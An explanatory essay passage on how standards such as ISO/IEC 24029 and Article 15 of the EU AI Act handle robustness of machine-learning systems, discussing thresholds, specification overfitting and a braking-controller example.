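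A notice from BSI, the British standards body, describes an interpolator's uncertainty and the maximum stable space as important for assessing robustness. But the 2021 report does not specify how large the stable space should be, and it calls robustness evaluation "case-specific" because organisations have different goals. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023* is the European edition of the same report.

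Part 2, the 2023 standard, is about formal methods. An engineer describes the network mathematically, states a requirement, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs must state a stability property. This can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output varies by less than a threshold, or an open one, such as how large the stable region is. In one example, the network must give a picture of a car the same label when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees, a figure that only illustrates the method.

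Part 3, the draft, covers statistical tests and has stricter procedural requirements. The assessor must set a failure-rate threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. A system passes a perturbation test if its failure rate is below the threshold. The assessor must also test meaningful combinations of perturbations, which matters because the traffic-sign classifiers in Berghoff and colleagues' study did worse when two changes occurred together. Estimates of the Lipschitz constant like CLEVER's may serve to compare models, but not to judge a single model in absolute terms.

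However, a loophole in the draft lets developers who set no threshold at the outset choose one during development, in light of the system's baseline performance. A developer who measures a failure rate of 4% could then set the limit at 5%. The developer would have to justify this limit in writing, but the draft contains no figure that would rule it out.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act makes robustness and accuracy central requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but there is no comparable figure for stability. According to Roth and colleagues, policymakers have not agreed on a definition of robustness, a way to measure it or a threshold.

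The Act leaves such details largely to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks standards organisations to draft them and publishes a reference to the result in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system meeting the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement, unless someone shows otherwise. If no such standard emerges, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for robustness.

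Roth and colleagues find two unstated assumptions in this arrangement: that every legal requirement has an accurate measure, and that changing a system to satisfy the measure will not make it worse overall. They expect compliance with a standard to make product liability claims much harder to win, so whoever chooses the measure will also influence who pays for an accident.

| Document | What it asks for | Who chooses the numbers |
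|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC report, part 1 (2021) | nothing binding; describes methods | the organisation doing the assessment |
| ISO/IEC standard, part 2 (2023) | a stated stability property, for proofs about noisy inputs | whoever states the property |
| ISO/IEC draft, part 3 (2025) | a justified threshold before the assessment | the assessor or developer |
| AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | robustness of high-risk systems | left to standards and benchmarks |
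| Confiance.ai procedure | a largest deviation for a stated perturbation | the project |

### Would a general requirement help?

A fixed numerical requirement could make systems worse. Roth and colleagues define specification overfitting as improvement on a specified measure at the expense of the main task or of other requirements. The simplest case is a classifier that always gives the same answer, which meets any sensitivity bound but is useless for the task. In a subtler case, the certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested often kept its label when people saw that the digit had changed.

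Suppose a law limited how often a text classifier may change its label when someone swaps neighbouring letters. A developer could train the classifier on such swaps until it passed, even if deleting letters or inserting invisible characters still changed its labels. Roth and colleagues cite Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), who showed that optimising one set of specified measures can have catastrophic effects on others.

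Researchers seldom look closely for specification overfitting. Of the 62 papers in the survey that tried to improve a specified measure, 16 contained no analysis that could reveal it, and six did not report accuracy on the main task. Among all 74 papers, only two compared several requirements and also examined the main task in depth. These figures do not measure how often specification overfitting happens.

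The objection applies equally to accuracy, another narrow measure that developers optimise, sometimes making systems less stable. The obvious remedy is to measure several things together. Requiring a minimum accuracy rules out a classifier that always gives the same answer, and test pairs whose answers should differ can expose one that ignores real changes. The National Academies also recommend that a separate team collect the verification data, which makes it harder for developers to tailor a system to the test.

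Another objection is that stability does not make a system safe. Komendantskaya describes a self-driving car approaching another car that is moving at constant speed. If the closing speed is v and the car can brake at a rate B, it needs a gap of more than v²/2B to avoid a collision. At 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², that is 40 m. The safety proof requires the network to brake at rate B or harder whenever the gap is larger than this. A network that never brakes is perfectly stable but violates that requirement.

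Stability can still be necessary for such a proof, because Komendantskaya's example assumes that the network receives the true distance, which a sensor may mismeasure. Suppose the car needs at least 70% braking and the sensor may be wrong by up to half a metre. If the network commands at least 75% at the true distance and satisfies the (ε, δ) condition for 0.5 m and 5 percentage points, it also commands at least 70% at the measured distance. MathWorks similarly requires both correctness and stability before it calls a network robust.

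Safeguards elsewhere in the system might make a stability requirement for the network unnecessary. The National Academies assume that trained components will always make mistakes and recommend designing the rest of the system to allow for them. If a car cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, it should slow down and approach until it can. The ISO/IEC draft also accepts organisational measures, such as handing control to a human operator. The assessment may then test whether the system detects when a handover is needed.

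These safeguards work only if the problem is detected. The National Academies concede that detectors for unfamiliar inputs are never perfect, partly because they rely on machine learning themselves. Small changes are also hard for them to detect. Readings of 19.9 m and 20.1 m are equally ordinary, and neither shows that controller B's command jumps between them. A human operator may also miss the jump, since Jensen and colleagues report that people often trust automated systems inappropriately.

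A safeguard can instead act on the output. Suppose a limiter lets the braking command change by at most 5 percentage points every tenth of a second. If B's command falls from 80% to 20%, the brakes ease off over 1.2 seconds instead of all at once. But if B's command rises from 20% to 80% in an emergency, the brakes also take 1.2 seconds to reach 80%. The underlying sensitivity remains, because two cars that stay 19.9 m and 20.1 m behind the vehicle ahead will still end up braking at 80% and 20%.

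The case against using the same numbers for every system is stronger. Wang and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who argue that testers with limited resources should focus on particular perturbations in particular risk scenarios rather than verify complete robustness. A draft of the 2023 ISO/IEC standard advised against requiring stability from a chaotic system, where tiny differences do lead to different outcomes. Jensen and colleagues point out that a vehicle may stay safe by changing its behaviour, for example by slowing down when snow covers the road.

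A developer can still choose ε and δ for one system and defend the choice. For the braking controller, ε depends on the sensor and δ on what the passengers and the drivers behind can tolerate. But developers may choose values their systems already meet. The 2021 ISO/IEC report allows for the relevant stakeholders to approve the criteria, so people other than the developer could object to a tolerance of 60 points.
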